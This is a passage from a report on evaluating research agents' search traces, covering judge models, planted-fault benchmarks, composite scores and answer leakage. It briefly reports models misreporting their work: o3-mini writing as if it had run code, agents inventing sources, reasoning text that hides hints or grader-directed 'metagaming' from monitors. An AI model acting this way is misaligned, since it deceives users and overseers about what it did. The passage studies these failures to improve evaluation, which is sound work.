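| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
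| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 |

DRIFT helps every model, but even the best model using it misses the first error in about three traces out of four. On the 400 hardest traces, no model using DRIFT found the first error in more than 12%. The gains come mainly from how DRIFT organises the task. When the researchers used the coding agents Codex and Claude Code instead of DRIFT, GPT-5.4's F₁ rose only to 34.5% and 37.7%. All four models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better.

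Some errors can't be detected from the trace alone. In run C, the agent found two sources that gave the same misprinted date. An annotator who knew that the reference answer was Edda Quillon could work back to that date, but a model given only the trace would have little reason to doubt it. TELBench includes an error only if the trace itself contains enough evidence to confirm it, so it leaves out mistakes like this one.

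### Another way to classify errors

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, separate technical faults from poor research. Their system-level errors include malformed tool calls, pages that block automated readers, and web addresses typed into a search engine. Their task-level errors for short-answer questions are:

- ignoring useful evidence in the results
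- relying on search snippets without opening the pages
- stopping too early
- following an irrelevant trail
- writing ineffective queries

They checked each step of MiroThinker-30B's runs on about 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. GPT-5 acted as the judge.

| Benchmark | Steps without a system-level error (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.1 | 17.0 |
| BrowseComp-zh (Chinese) | 78.8 | 42.0 |
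| GAIA | 27.9 | 63.1 |
| XBench-DS | 62.8 | 73.0 |

The agent answered most GAIA questions correctly even though nearly three-quarters of the steps had a technical fault. On BrowseComp, most answers were wrong despite mostly sound technical steps. An agent can often recover from a technical fault by trying another tool or page, but this comparison doesn't show that such faults are harmless, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

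The two agents differ more clearly in their task-level labels. GPT-5-mini often stopped too early, in 75 of 100 runs on XBench-DS and 41 of 103 on GAIA. MiroThinker seldom did so on XBench-DS. Its main problem on BrowseComp was ineffective queries, with 47 cases in 100 runs. A developer might respond by making GPT-5-mini check its evidence before it answers and training MiroThinker to write better queries.

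Yu and colleagues find that the share of runs without task-level errors closely matches accuracy, and they treat this as support for their categories. For MiroThinker on BrowseComp, both figures are 17%. But their instructions give the judge the reference answer and define success as retrieving the information that matches it, so much of the agreement results from how the judging is set up. The published instructions also omit two of the five error types, ignored evidence and reliance on snippets, although the results count both, so the judge presumably used another version.

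The three methods would probably describe the four Torvay runs as follows. The last column uses the categories in Yu and colleagues' published instructions.

| Run | Evidence graph | Error span | Task-level label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Chain of searches to the answer | None | Success |
| B | Prior knowledge feeds the answer | The unsupported final answer | Stopped too early |
| C | Chain of searches to the answer | Accepting the misprinted date | Information missing |
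| D | Same as run A | None, unless the annotator trusts the old reference | Information missing |

Sang and colleagues draw their graphs without the reference answer, so a change of museum director does not affect the graphs. A judge that compares the trace with an outdated reference would wrongly report a faulty search in run D.

### Combining the measures into one score

A single score makes agents easier to rank, but someone has to decide how much each measure counts. In Chen, Jiang and colleagues' *TRACE* (2026), the score for one run is

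utility = correct × √(efficiency × quality)

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because efficiency and quality are multiplied, a run can't fully make up for a low value in one with a high value in the other. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5.

The efficiency score falls as the agent's actions use more resources, and it falls further when consecutive actions return similar text and bring the agent no closer to the answer. A program judges progress by measuring how closely each result resembles the reference answer. This works poorly for sequential questions. The library page in run A was essential because it named the museum, but it could count as no progress because it did not mention Edda Quillon.

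Quality is the average of two scores, one for how well the cited evidence supports the claims in the answer and one for how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information that the researchers planted. The researchers chose to weight these two scores equally, and did the same for efficiency and quality. They show that ranking by one measure at a time changes the order, but do not report the combined score under other weights.

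The published utilities also do not fit the formula. AgentFounder, an open agent, answered 60.1% of questions correctly but has a utility of 0.81. If wrong answers score zero, its average cannot be that high. The last column below is accuracy multiplied by √(efficiency × quality), a rough estimate of the utility the formula implies.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Efficiency | Quality | Published utility | Estimate |
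|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| AgentFounder-30B | 60.1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | 62.5 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| ReSum-GRPO | 58.8 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Chen and colleagues rank AgentFounder first among the open agents. It leads them on both efficiency and quality, so it would stay first however the two were weighted. But it is level with WebSailor-V2 if wrong answers count as zero. The order of the two commercial systems does depend on the weights. By the same estimate, OpenAI's system overtakes Google's if the weight on quality rises from 0.5 to more than about 0.69.

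*MiroEval* (2026), by the MiroMind team, scores systems that write long reports, but its process score raises the same issue. A judge model rates the research itself on breadth, depth, refinement, critical thinking and efficiency. It also rates alignment: whether the report includes what the research found, whether the research supports the report's conclusions, and whether the system dealt with conflicting sources. The process score is

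process = α × research quality + (1 − α) × alignment

The published results match α = 0.5. On the 70 text-only tasks, MiroThinker-H1 scored 70.4 for research quality and 78.9 for alignment, for a combined process score of 74.7. OpenAI Deep Research scored 72.0 and 74.1, for a combined score of 73.1, and would move ahead if α were above 0.75. The choice of α matters more for Qwen-3.5-Plus, which ranked third of 13 systems for research quality, last for alignment and eleventh on the combined score.

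The overall score gives equal weight to the process, the quality of the report and its factual accuracy. MiroThinker-H1 comes first with 77.5, ahead of OpenAI's system with 76.7. MiroMind designed the test and also develops MiroThinker. A ranking by human reviewers supports the automatic one, with a Kendall's τ of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. But the lead is narrow, and OpenAI's system has the higher factual accuracy, at 83.3 against 81.1. OpenAI's system would come first if factual accuracy counted for just over half of the total and the other two parts shared the rest equally.

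## Can a judge model be trusted to assess a trace?

MiroEval's process scores and Yu and colleagues' error counts both come from judge models that read traces. A judge model is rarely wrong when it compares an answer such as "Edda Quillon" with a reference answer, but assessing a trace is much harder.

### Why a trace is harder to mark than an answer

A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the decisive error may be a single sentence. Wang and colleagues found that models were worse at locating errors in traces with more spans. Larger models in the Qwen family were not consistently better at it than smaller ones.

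The judge also has no reference search to compare a trace with. One agent might find Torvay's mapmaker through a map catalogue and another through a biography of Ilse Marrend. Both searches could be sound even if they share no queries.

The judge often lacks context too, because a trace contains only what the agent retrieved. If the agent never looked for a rival mapmaker, the trace shows that omission but not whether a rival exists.

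*BabelJudge* (2026) lists further problems when judges compare two traces. A judge may prefer the longer trace even if the extra steps add nothing, and it may miss calls to nonexistent tools or calls with wrong values.

### Planting known faults

To measure how much judges miss, Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, added known faults to traces and reports from research agents. They built each test pair in four steps:

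1. Choose one step of a trace, or one passage of a report, and check that it does not already contain the fault they want to add.
2. Have a language model rewrite only that part so that it contains the fault and still reads naturally.
3. Filter out pairs with formatting errors or no real change.
4. Have two annotators confirm that the new version contains the intended fault, that the original does not, and that the edit introduced no other major fault.

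The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's κ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The original may contain other faults, but they appear in both versions.

The benchmark, REFLECT, has 272 pairs of traces with ten types of fault:

| Part of the trace | Fault | Pairs | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Execution stagnation | 29 | Searches for the mapmaker again after finding her |
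| Reasoning | Shallow reflection | 40 | Restates the task without saying what is still missing |
| Reasoning | Evidence omission | 36 | Ignores a retrieved page that names the museum |
| Reasoning | Evidence fabrication | 35 | Mentions a museum report that no search returned |
| Tool use | Wrong tool selection | 11 | Sends a calculation to the search engine |
| Tool use | Constraint drop | 11 | Searches for any map of Torvay, not the first printed one |
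| Tool use | Argument corruption | 28 | Searches for "Ilse Marland" |
| Tool use | Result irrelevance | 28 | A search for the museum returns ferry timetables |
| Tool use | Wrong source citation | 28 | Cites the map history for the director's name |
| Tool use | Tool response hallucination | 26 | Gives an opening date that appears in no source |

Another 200 pairs consist of reports. Their faults are incomplete coverage, irrelevant material, bad citations, missing evidence, fabrication, poor expression and incoherence.

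### Which faults did the judges miss?

Fourteen models acted as judges. In the main test, a judge read the two versions separately and scored each from 1 to 5 on several qualities, such as coherence and agreement with the evidence. The judge passed if it gave the original the higher average score.

Suppose the original trace gets 4, 4, 3 and 4, an average of 3.75. If the faulty version gets 4, 3, 3 and 4, its average is 3.5 and the judge passes. If it gets the same four scores as the original, the judge fails, because a tie counts as a miss.

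The table shows the percentage of pairs that four of the judges got right.

| Fault group | Pairs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: shallow reflection | 40 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 57.5 |
| Reasoning: stagnation | 29 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| Reasoning: omitted or fabricated evidence | 71 | 33.8 | 19.7 | 21.1 | 38.0 |
| Tools: wrong tool | 11 | 90.9 | 63.6 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
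| Tools: faulty queries or irrelevant results | 67 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Tools: wrong citations or invented facts | 54 | 37.0 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 24.1 |
| Reports: coverage and relevance | 58 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 29.3 | 43.1 |
| Reports: evidence and citations | 83 | 33.7 | 51.8 | 37.3 | 43.4 |
| Reports: expression | 30 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| Reports: incoherence | 29 | 48.3 | 55.2 | 48.3 | 65.5 |

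The best overall results were 45.7% for reasoning (GPT-OSS-120B), 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports (both GPT-5.3-Codex). However, GPT-5.3-Codex caught only 26.4% of the reasoning faults.

Wang, He and colleagues conclude that judges are especially poor at checking evidence. Their results support this for reasoning, where even the best judge caught only 38.0% of omissions and fabrications. To catch a fabrication, a judge has to compare the claim with everything the agent had retrieved by then. The results are less clear elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on wrong citations and invented facts than on faulty queries and irrelevant results, and GPT-5.3-Codex caught more evidence faults than expression faults in reports.

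The high scores for wrong tools are uncertain because there were only 11 pairs. GPT-5.4 got ten right, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%.

Qwen3-32B got none of the 140 reasoning pairs right, whereas a judge that picked a version at random would get about 70. It must have given the two versions equal scores in most cases, so accuracy below 50% does not mean that a judge did worse than guessing. The low results partly reflect a coarse scale, on which one bad step in a long trace may not change any score.

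Some misses are also harmless. One of the expression faults only changes a verb so that it no longer agrees with its subject, and a judge could reasonably give both reports the same score. Missing that fault counts as much as missing a fabricated source, which matters far more. The judges are no longer the strongest models available, so current ones may do better.

### Judging one step at a time

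Judges caught more faults when they rated a single step, with the earlier steps as context. The share of reasoning faults they caught rose from 37.1% to 55.7% for GPT-5.4, from 24.1% to 55.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0% to 21.4% for Qwen3-32B. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed shallow reflection and irrelevant material more easily when they saw the whole trace or report.

Scoring different qualities separately helped mainly with reports. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 23.2% to 56.9% when the model judged reports passage by passage, but made almost no difference for single reasoning steps.

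The step-by-step test is easier than real use because the judge is given the step that contains the fault. Someone who doesn't know where the fault is has to have every step judged, and false alarms add up. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of each other, the chance that it flags at least one step in a sound trace of 12 steps is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Judges also did worse, particularly with traces, when they had to pick the original from a group that included four to seven faulty versions. Developers give a judge a similar task when they use it to choose the best of several runs.

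### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers often test a judge by having a human annotator pick the better of two runs and checking whether the judge agrees. But annotators may value different things, and a preference doesn't identify the fault that a judge missed. If researchers plant a fault in a run instead, they know its type and position and can check that it is there.

The drawback is that a planted fault doesn't change the steps that follow it. If an agent really searched for "Ilse Marland", it would get different results and might follow them to the wrong museum. In an edited trace, the later steps still concern Ilse Marrend. A planted fault is therefore less damaging than a natural one, but the mismatch may also make it easier to spot.

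A high detection rate can be misleading if the judge also flags sound runs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows this with a simulated customer-support desk, where a script performs each task correctly and a program then adds one fault. The program replays the changed tool calls, so their results are real. The judges were two small open models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged (%) | Sound runs flagged (%) |
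|---|---|---|
| 14B model, sees only the request and the reply | 61.3 | 33 |
| 14B model, checks every step | 85.7 | 0 |
| 8B model, checks every step | 99.0 | 100 |

The 8B model's detection rate looks best because it flags everything. The 14B model that saw only the reply flagged 34 to 76% of the runs with each of four fault types that left the reply unchanged. It could not have detected those faults, because its input was the same as for the sound runs, which it flagged just as often. REFLECT avoids this problem by giving a judge credit only when it scores the original higher than its faulty copy.

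The judge's instructions also affect how well it detects faults. When the 14B model saw every step but had to assess only the reply, it flagged runs with those four fault types at a rate 69 percentage points higher than their sound counterparts. When it had to check each step, the difference was 100 points. These runs follow a six-step script, so the results probably overstate how well such a judge would do on a long web search. Mohammadi also notes that an agent's own mistakes come in a different mix from the planted ones.

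### Do judges agree with people?

For natural errors, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces. A quarter of the traces come from HotpotQA and a quarter from GAIA. The rest come from two tests of other kinds of tool use. Each step gets one of three labels:

- +1 if it is correct and makes progress
- 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link to a page that has gone
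- −1 if it is wrong or harmful

Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning agreed with the experts most often, on 81.6% of steps. The best open model reached 68.5%. Two experts agreed on 89.1% of steps, but both could see labels suggested by language models, which may have raised their agreement. A separate group that labelled 100 traces without the suggestions matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, only slightly more often than the best model did.

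The judge was less reliable at finding where a run first went wrong, and was correct on 65.8% of traces. Models did far worse on TELBench, but the tests differ. Every TELBench trace contains an error, whereas Fan and colleagues include many sound traces and give credit when the judge flags nothing in them. Many of their traces are also short, with successful HotpotQA runs averaging only 2.7 steps.

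Judges labeled steps as correct too often, and they had the most difficulty with neutral ones. In the six-search Torvay example, the search for the museum's history found no evidence. A judge may call it progress because it concerns the right museum, or a mistake because it found nothing.

Imperfect step labels can still be useful. Fan and colleagues had models choose one of eight runs for each question in a set from GAIA. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning chose a correct run for 56.6% of the questions when it judged only whether each run had succeeded, and for 64.2% when it also used step labels. These percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the gain is four questions and could be due to chance.

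### A judge against a graph score

Sang and colleagues compared their graph score with a GPT-5.2 judge that read the full trace and predicted whether the answer was correct. The judge did not see the reference answer and was told not to use outside knowledge. Across 1,350 runs, of which 573 were correct, the published percentages imply these counts:

| | Judge reading the trace | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
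| Correct runs accepted | 272 of 573 (47.5%) | 430 of 573 (75.0%) |
| Wrong runs accepted | 53 of 777 | 159 of 777 |
| Accepted runs that were correct | 83.7% | 73.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 73.8% | 77.6% |

Both methods are more accurate than rejecting every run, which would have been right 57.6% of the time. The judge is stricter than the graph score. It rejects more than half of the correct runs, but fewer of the runs it accepts are wrong. That might make it preferable for choosing answers to publish without further checks, though the graph score might be better for collecting as many good runs as possible.

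The comparison favours the graph score in one respect. The researchers set its cut-off for each agent and question type using other questions whose marks they knew, but they made no such adjustment for the judge, which had to answer yes or no.

A second judge, which saw only the question, the queries and the answer, had an AUC of 0.628 when calculated from its yes-or-no verdicts but 0.794 from its stated confidence. A more lenient cut-off might therefore have helped the full-trace judge too.

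The graph score did not benefit from a stronger model, because GPT-5.2 also identified the graphs' evidence links. Each graph cost about $1.88 to build.

### What is missing from the trace

Even a perfect judge can assess only what the trace contains. If the model in run A already remembered Edda Quillon but never wrote this down, neither the judge nor Sang and colleagues' graphs could detect it.

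The summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic provide in place of raw reasoning can omit more than the raw reasoning does. Suppose the model in run B wrote "I think it is Quillon, but I may be confusing two museums", but the summary reads "Identified the director as Quillon". A judge given only the summary cannot detect the uncertainty.

The raw text can also give a reason that did not drive the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful if the question affects the answer through the written reasoning, and sets out three conditions:

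- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning makes the answer more predictable.
- **Completeness:** it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Run A's reasoning could be sufficient to reach its answer without being necessary. To test this, a researcher could change "Edda Quillon" to another name in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the model still answered "Edda Quillon", its answer did not depend on that text.

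A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), when researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a model given 4 as the answer worked backwards and chose an intermediate value to fit. Models also make mistakes in their written reasoning and then give the right answer without mentioning a correction.

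Both models date from early 2025, and a hint in a prompt differs from a page found during a search, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The evidence in newer papers is also mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason are more faithful than other models but far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task, and one in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

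Reasoning text can be incomplete and still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring this text can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In a later post, OpenAI says it cares less about whether the text records every computation than about whether a reader can follow it. For example, a model may omit that 2 × 2 = 4 without misleading a reader who already knows it.

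A judge can find a motive in a trace only if the model writes it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", where a model's written reasoning discusses how graders will score it. The same thought could influence a model that doesn't write it down. The card warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

### What the log establishes and what the text suggests

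The tool log and the reasoning text therefore support different conclusions about run A:

| Question | Tool log | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent open the staff page? | Yes, it records the call and the result | May say so, but could be wrong |
| Did the page name Edda Quillon? | Yes, it contains the text that the page reader returned | May misquote the page |
| Why did the agent search for the notebooks? | Shows only that the question mentions them and the query followed | Gives a reason, which may be incomplete or false |
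| Did the page determine the answer? | Shows only that the name was available | Suggests that it did |

Comparing an agent's reasoning with what it then did can expose some faults. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes one run in which the agent reached the right conclusion in its reasoning and then gave an answer that contradicted it. In another, the model wrote that it was unsure of a date, decided not to search, and gave a false date with an invented source. The log has no record of a search, and the model's doubt appears in its text.

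Ordinary code can check much of the log without a judge. In Mohammadi's support desk, a program with eight fixed rules caught every skipped check, invented product code, unauthorised refund and early stop, and raised no false alarms on the 100 sound runs. It missed every false promise in the replies because none of its rules covered their wording. The 14B judge that checked each step caught only 18% of those promises.

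## How often does a correct answer come from an unsound search?

Runs fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is correct and whether the search is sound. Runs A, B and C from the Torvay question are each in a different group.

| | Sound search | Unsound search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Run A: found the mapmaker, the notebooks and the staff page | Run B: guessed from memory |
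| Wrong answer | Run C: searched carefully but relied on a misprint | A run that guesses from memory and names the wrong person |

Accuracy counts every run in the top row, whether or not the search was sound. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs: 56 with a sound search and a correct answer (like run A), 4 with an unsound search and a correct answer (like run B), 14 with a sound search and a wrong answer (like run C), and 26 with an unsound search and a wrong answer. Its accuracy is 60%, and 4 of its 60 correct answers (7%) come from unsound searches, while 4 of its 30 unsound searches (13%) end in a correct answer. A study may measure one of these last two rates without giving enough information to calculate the other.

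Both figures depend on how a sound search is defined. A lenient test requires only that the run retrieved a document from which the answer follows, while a strict test requires that the agent confirmed every clue in the question.

### The case that accuracy misleads

In *TRACE*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues argue that accuracy creates a "high-score illusion", because an agent gets full credit for a right answer even if its search was roundabout or it invented evidence. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the highest accuracy of the open agents but one of the lowest utility scores. They attribute the low utility to inefficiency, so the example tells us more about how efficiently the agent searched than about whether evidence supported its answers.

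Their own measure of support gives a more favourable picture. A model estimates the probability that the cited evidence supports each claim in an answer, and the grounding score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. One unsupported claim lowers it sharply. For three claims at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, it is

(0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.36

DeepSeek-V3.1 averages 0.90, which would be impossible if more than 10% of the scored runs had a grounding of zero.

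In the position paper *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Findings of EACL 2026), Gritta, Paul and colleagues make a similar case for critical fields such as medicine and law. They warn that a correct answer can hide skipped steps, outdated facts from memory and fabricated tool calls.

They propose a checklist for each task. An annotator writes yes-or-no questions about the recommended steps, and a judge model answers them from the whole trace. The compliance score is the share of "yes" answers, and a weighted version gives riskier steps more weight. A checklist for the Torvay question might be:

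1. Did the agent search for the mapmaker?
2. Did it identify the mapmaker as Ilse Marrend?
3. Did it search for the mapmaker's notebooks?
4. Did it open a museum's staff page?

Run A scores 4/4, run C 3/4 and run B only 1/4, even though B's answer is right and C's is wrong.

Gritta and colleagues tried this with three models on 15 GAIA questions and five new ones. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and 94 to 99% of its checklist answers matched a human annotator's. The table gives the unweighted compliance scores.

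| Model | GAIA: compliance (%) | GAIA: correct answers | New questions: compliance (%) | New questions: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.1 | 8 of 15 | 82.9 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.1 | 5 of 15 | 80.1 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini | 51.9 | 6 of 15 | 43.8 | 2 of 5 |

On GAIA, o3-mini followed far fewer of the recommended steps than GPT-4.1-mini but answered one more question correctly. Gritta and colleagues also observed that o3-mini sometimes wrote as if it had run code or gathered data when it had not, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

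The compliance scores average right and wrong runs together, so they do not show how many of the 28 right answers came from poor searches. Not every departure from a checklist is a fault, either. On one new task, GPT-4.1 gave the right answer and failed only one check, because it added up some numbers itself instead of running code. Its weighted score was 84, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 on the same task and got the answer wrong.

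### Why luck should be rare on hard questions

The opposing argument is that blind guesses are almost never right on questions like BrowseComp's, so a correct answer is good evidence of a successful search.

Let *u* be the share of runs with an unsound search, *g* the chance that such a run is right anyway, and *s* the chance that a run with a sound search is right. The share of right answers that come from unsound searches is

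ug / (ug + (1 − u)s)

With u = 0.4, g = 0.02 and s = 0.9, this is 0.008/0.548, or 1.5%, even though four searches in ten were unsound.

Liu and colleagues' results on BrowseComp-Plus support this argument. On 366 of the 830 questions, some of their six agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. The agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not.

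The share of right answers that came from runs without a gold document depends on these rates and on the number of runs in each group. If the groups were the same size, the share would be 2.2/(73.8 + 2.2), or 2.9%. If twice as many runs lacked a gold document as had one, it would be 5.6%.

Across all the questions, correct runs in the same study retrieved about 92% of the gold documents on average. A run that retrieved none counts as zero in that average, so at most about 8% of correct runs can have retrieved none.

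By the lenient test, few right answers on this benchmark came from unsound searches. But prior knowledge can also lead an agent to a gold document. If the model in run B had searched for "Edda Quillon museum director", it might have found the staff page without learning who drew the map.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether agents search for answers or only verify what they already know. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that, on established benchmarks, leading agents mostly use the web to confirm answers they already have. Their search performance falls sharply when they need information they don't already have.

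Confirming a remembered answer can be sound. If the agent checks it against every clue, the answer is as well supported as if the agent had started without one in mind. The risk is that the agent stops at the first page that mentions the answer.

Current models may also be right without a gold document more than 2.2% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol answered about half of the BrowseComp-Plus questions in CMASS without any search. Those questions may not be typical, but a model that remembers so many answers could search badly and still often be right.

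### Runs where the graph and the answer disagree

Sang and colleagues examined 100 runs in which the graph score, which rates how the evidence connects to the answer, disagreed with the outcome label. In 68 of them the score was high but the answer was wrong, and in the other 32 the score was low but the answer was right.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | High score, wrong answer | Low score, right answer | Share of the agent's runs (%) |
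|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | 28.9 | 18 | 3 | 7.8 |
| MiroThinker | 50.0 | 3 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 57.4 | 4 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Tongyi's harness with GPT-5 | 58.1 | 11 | 9 | 7.4 |
| Tongyi's harness with Qwen3-32B | 17.8 | 32 | 1 | 12.2 |

The estimated share of right answers that came from unsound searches depends on the cut-off used. Sang and colleagues picked out runs whose scores were unusually high or low for the outcome, and these included 32 of the five agents' 573 right answers, or 5.6%. When they used the same score to predict which answers were correct, their cut-off rejected 143 of the 573 right answers, or 25%.

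The ratio of 68 to 32 is no more informative, because the researchers selected cases separately for each agent and benchmark, and an agent that is usually wrong has more wrong answers to select from. The Qwen3-32B agent was wrong on about 222 of its 270 questions and accounted for nearly half of the 68 cases.

A sound search can also get a low score. Many of the correct answers with low scores came from agents that searched too much, for example by sending nearly identical queries, which scattered the evidence across the graph. Fewer came from agents that relied on prior knowledge, as run B did.

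High scores can also be misleading. In one run that gave a wrong answer, the agent settled on a candidate without evidence and kept gathering facts about it, even after retrieving some that contradicted the question. The graph scored highly because the searches were well connected, but unlike run C's, the search was unsound.

### Right answers with unchecked clues

In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure illusory completion. The agent stops as if the task were complete, although the evidence contradicts one of the question's requirements or leaves it unresolved.

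To detect such cases, they have a judge model go through the trace and keep a ledger. For each candidate answer and each clue, the judge records whether the retrieved evidence supports the clue, refutes it or leaves it unknown. It separately records whether the agent affirms the clue, denies it or doesn't address it. Suppose an agent answers "Skerrin Light" to the version of the lighthouse question with four clues:

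| Clue | Retrieved evidence | Agent's view |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in the 1870s | Supports it | Affirmed |
| It appears on a postage stamp | Unknown | Affirmed |
| A keeper later published a book | Supports it | Affirmed |
| The book was about mosses | Unknown | Not addressed |

The answer is right, but Ko and colleagues would class it as "underverified" because the evidence does not support every clue. They describe four ways in which this happens:

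- Bare assertion: the agent treats a clue as confirmed without evidence, as with the stamp.
- Overlooked refutation: the agent misses evidence against its answer. It might answer "Ardo Point" despite having read that this lighthouse opened in 1902.
- Stagnation: the agent repeats unproductive searches and then stops with a clue still unconfirmed.
- Premature exit: the agent stops without ever addressing a clue, as with the mosses.

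Ko and colleagues find that illusory completion is frequent and occurs with correct answers as well as wrong ones. Giving agents a running record of which clues the evidence had confirmed reduced underverified answers by up to 26.5% and improved accuracy by up to 11.6%, which suggests that unchecked clues cause some of the wrong answers.

This is a strict test, and even a careful agent will often fail it. Zhao and colleagues split BrowseComp-Plus questions into about 13 requirements each. If an agent confirms each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it confirms all 13 in only

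0.95¹³ = 51%

of its runs.

An unchecked clue matters more if it would have excluded more rival answers. With the frequencies assumed earlier, the four clues about Skerrin Light leave an expected 0.02 rivals. That rises to 0.2 if an agent skips only the date, which one lighthouse in 10 fits, and to 1 if it skips only the stamp, which one in 50 fits. In the run in the table, the agent confirmed neither the stamp nor the mosses, so about 50 other lighthouses would fit what it had established. It was right largely by luck. An agent that skipped only the date would have had a strong case, but both answers count as underverified.

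*DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites a SeekBench finding that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. That figure includes wrong answers, so the share of right answers that were premature may differ. If 40% of all the answers were right, for example, at least 41% of those right answers must have been premature, because the agents had enough evidence in only 23.5% of runs.

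### Easy, yes-or-no and well-known questions

A correct answer is more likely to come from an unsound search when the question has few possible answers or the model already knows the answer. The table applies the earlier formula to four kinds of question, again assuming that 40% of searches are unsound and that a sound search has a 90% chance of giving the right answer. The values of *g* in the first and last rows are only illustrations.

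| Kind of question | Chance that an unsound search is right (*g*) | Share of right answers from unsound searches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of possible answers | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| Four options, random guess | 0.25 | 16 |
| Yes or no, random guess | 0.50 | 27 |
| Well-known fact | 0.90 | 40 |

In the last row, an unsound search leads to a right answer as often as a sound one does. The share of right answers that come from unsound searches therefore equals the share of all searches that are unsound, so a grader can't use a right answer to judge whether the search was sound.

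The wording of a question can change how easily an agent guesses the correct answer. An agent with no evidence can be right half the time on a yes-or-no question such as "Did a botanist draw the first printed map of Torvay?" Asking for the botanist's name makes a correct guess much less likely.

Medical exam questions resemble the case in the last row of the table. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks with web search on and off. On MedQA, a set of four-option exam questions, the agent scored 91.3% with search and 89.0% without.

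The two scores add up to 180.3%, so the agent must have answered at least 80.3% of the questions correctly both with and without search. These questions account for at least 88% of its correct answers with search. The agent may have searched properly on them, but its correct answers are not evidence that it did.

Search made more difference on 149 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, raising the score from 15.4% to 24.8%. Of the questions the agent answered correctly with search, it got at least 38% wrong without search.

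### Leaked answers

An agent can also be right because it found a leaked answer online. The main purpose of Wang and colleagues' study was to measure such search-time contamination, which they divide into three levels:

- Metadata leakage: the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or to a site likely to host its questions.
- Context leakage: the agent retrieves the question's wording or source, but not its answer.
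- Answer leakage: the agent retrieves both the question and its answer.

They detect metadata leakage from patterns in web addresses, and context leakage from the longest stretch of text a page shares with the question. They use a judge model to classify whether a page reveals the answer. Measured against human labels on one benchmark, the judge found 83.3% of the answer leaks and produced no false positives, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than those below.

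| Benchmark | Questions | Score without search (%) | Score with search (%) | Questions with an answer leak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.7 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 7.7 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 24.3 |
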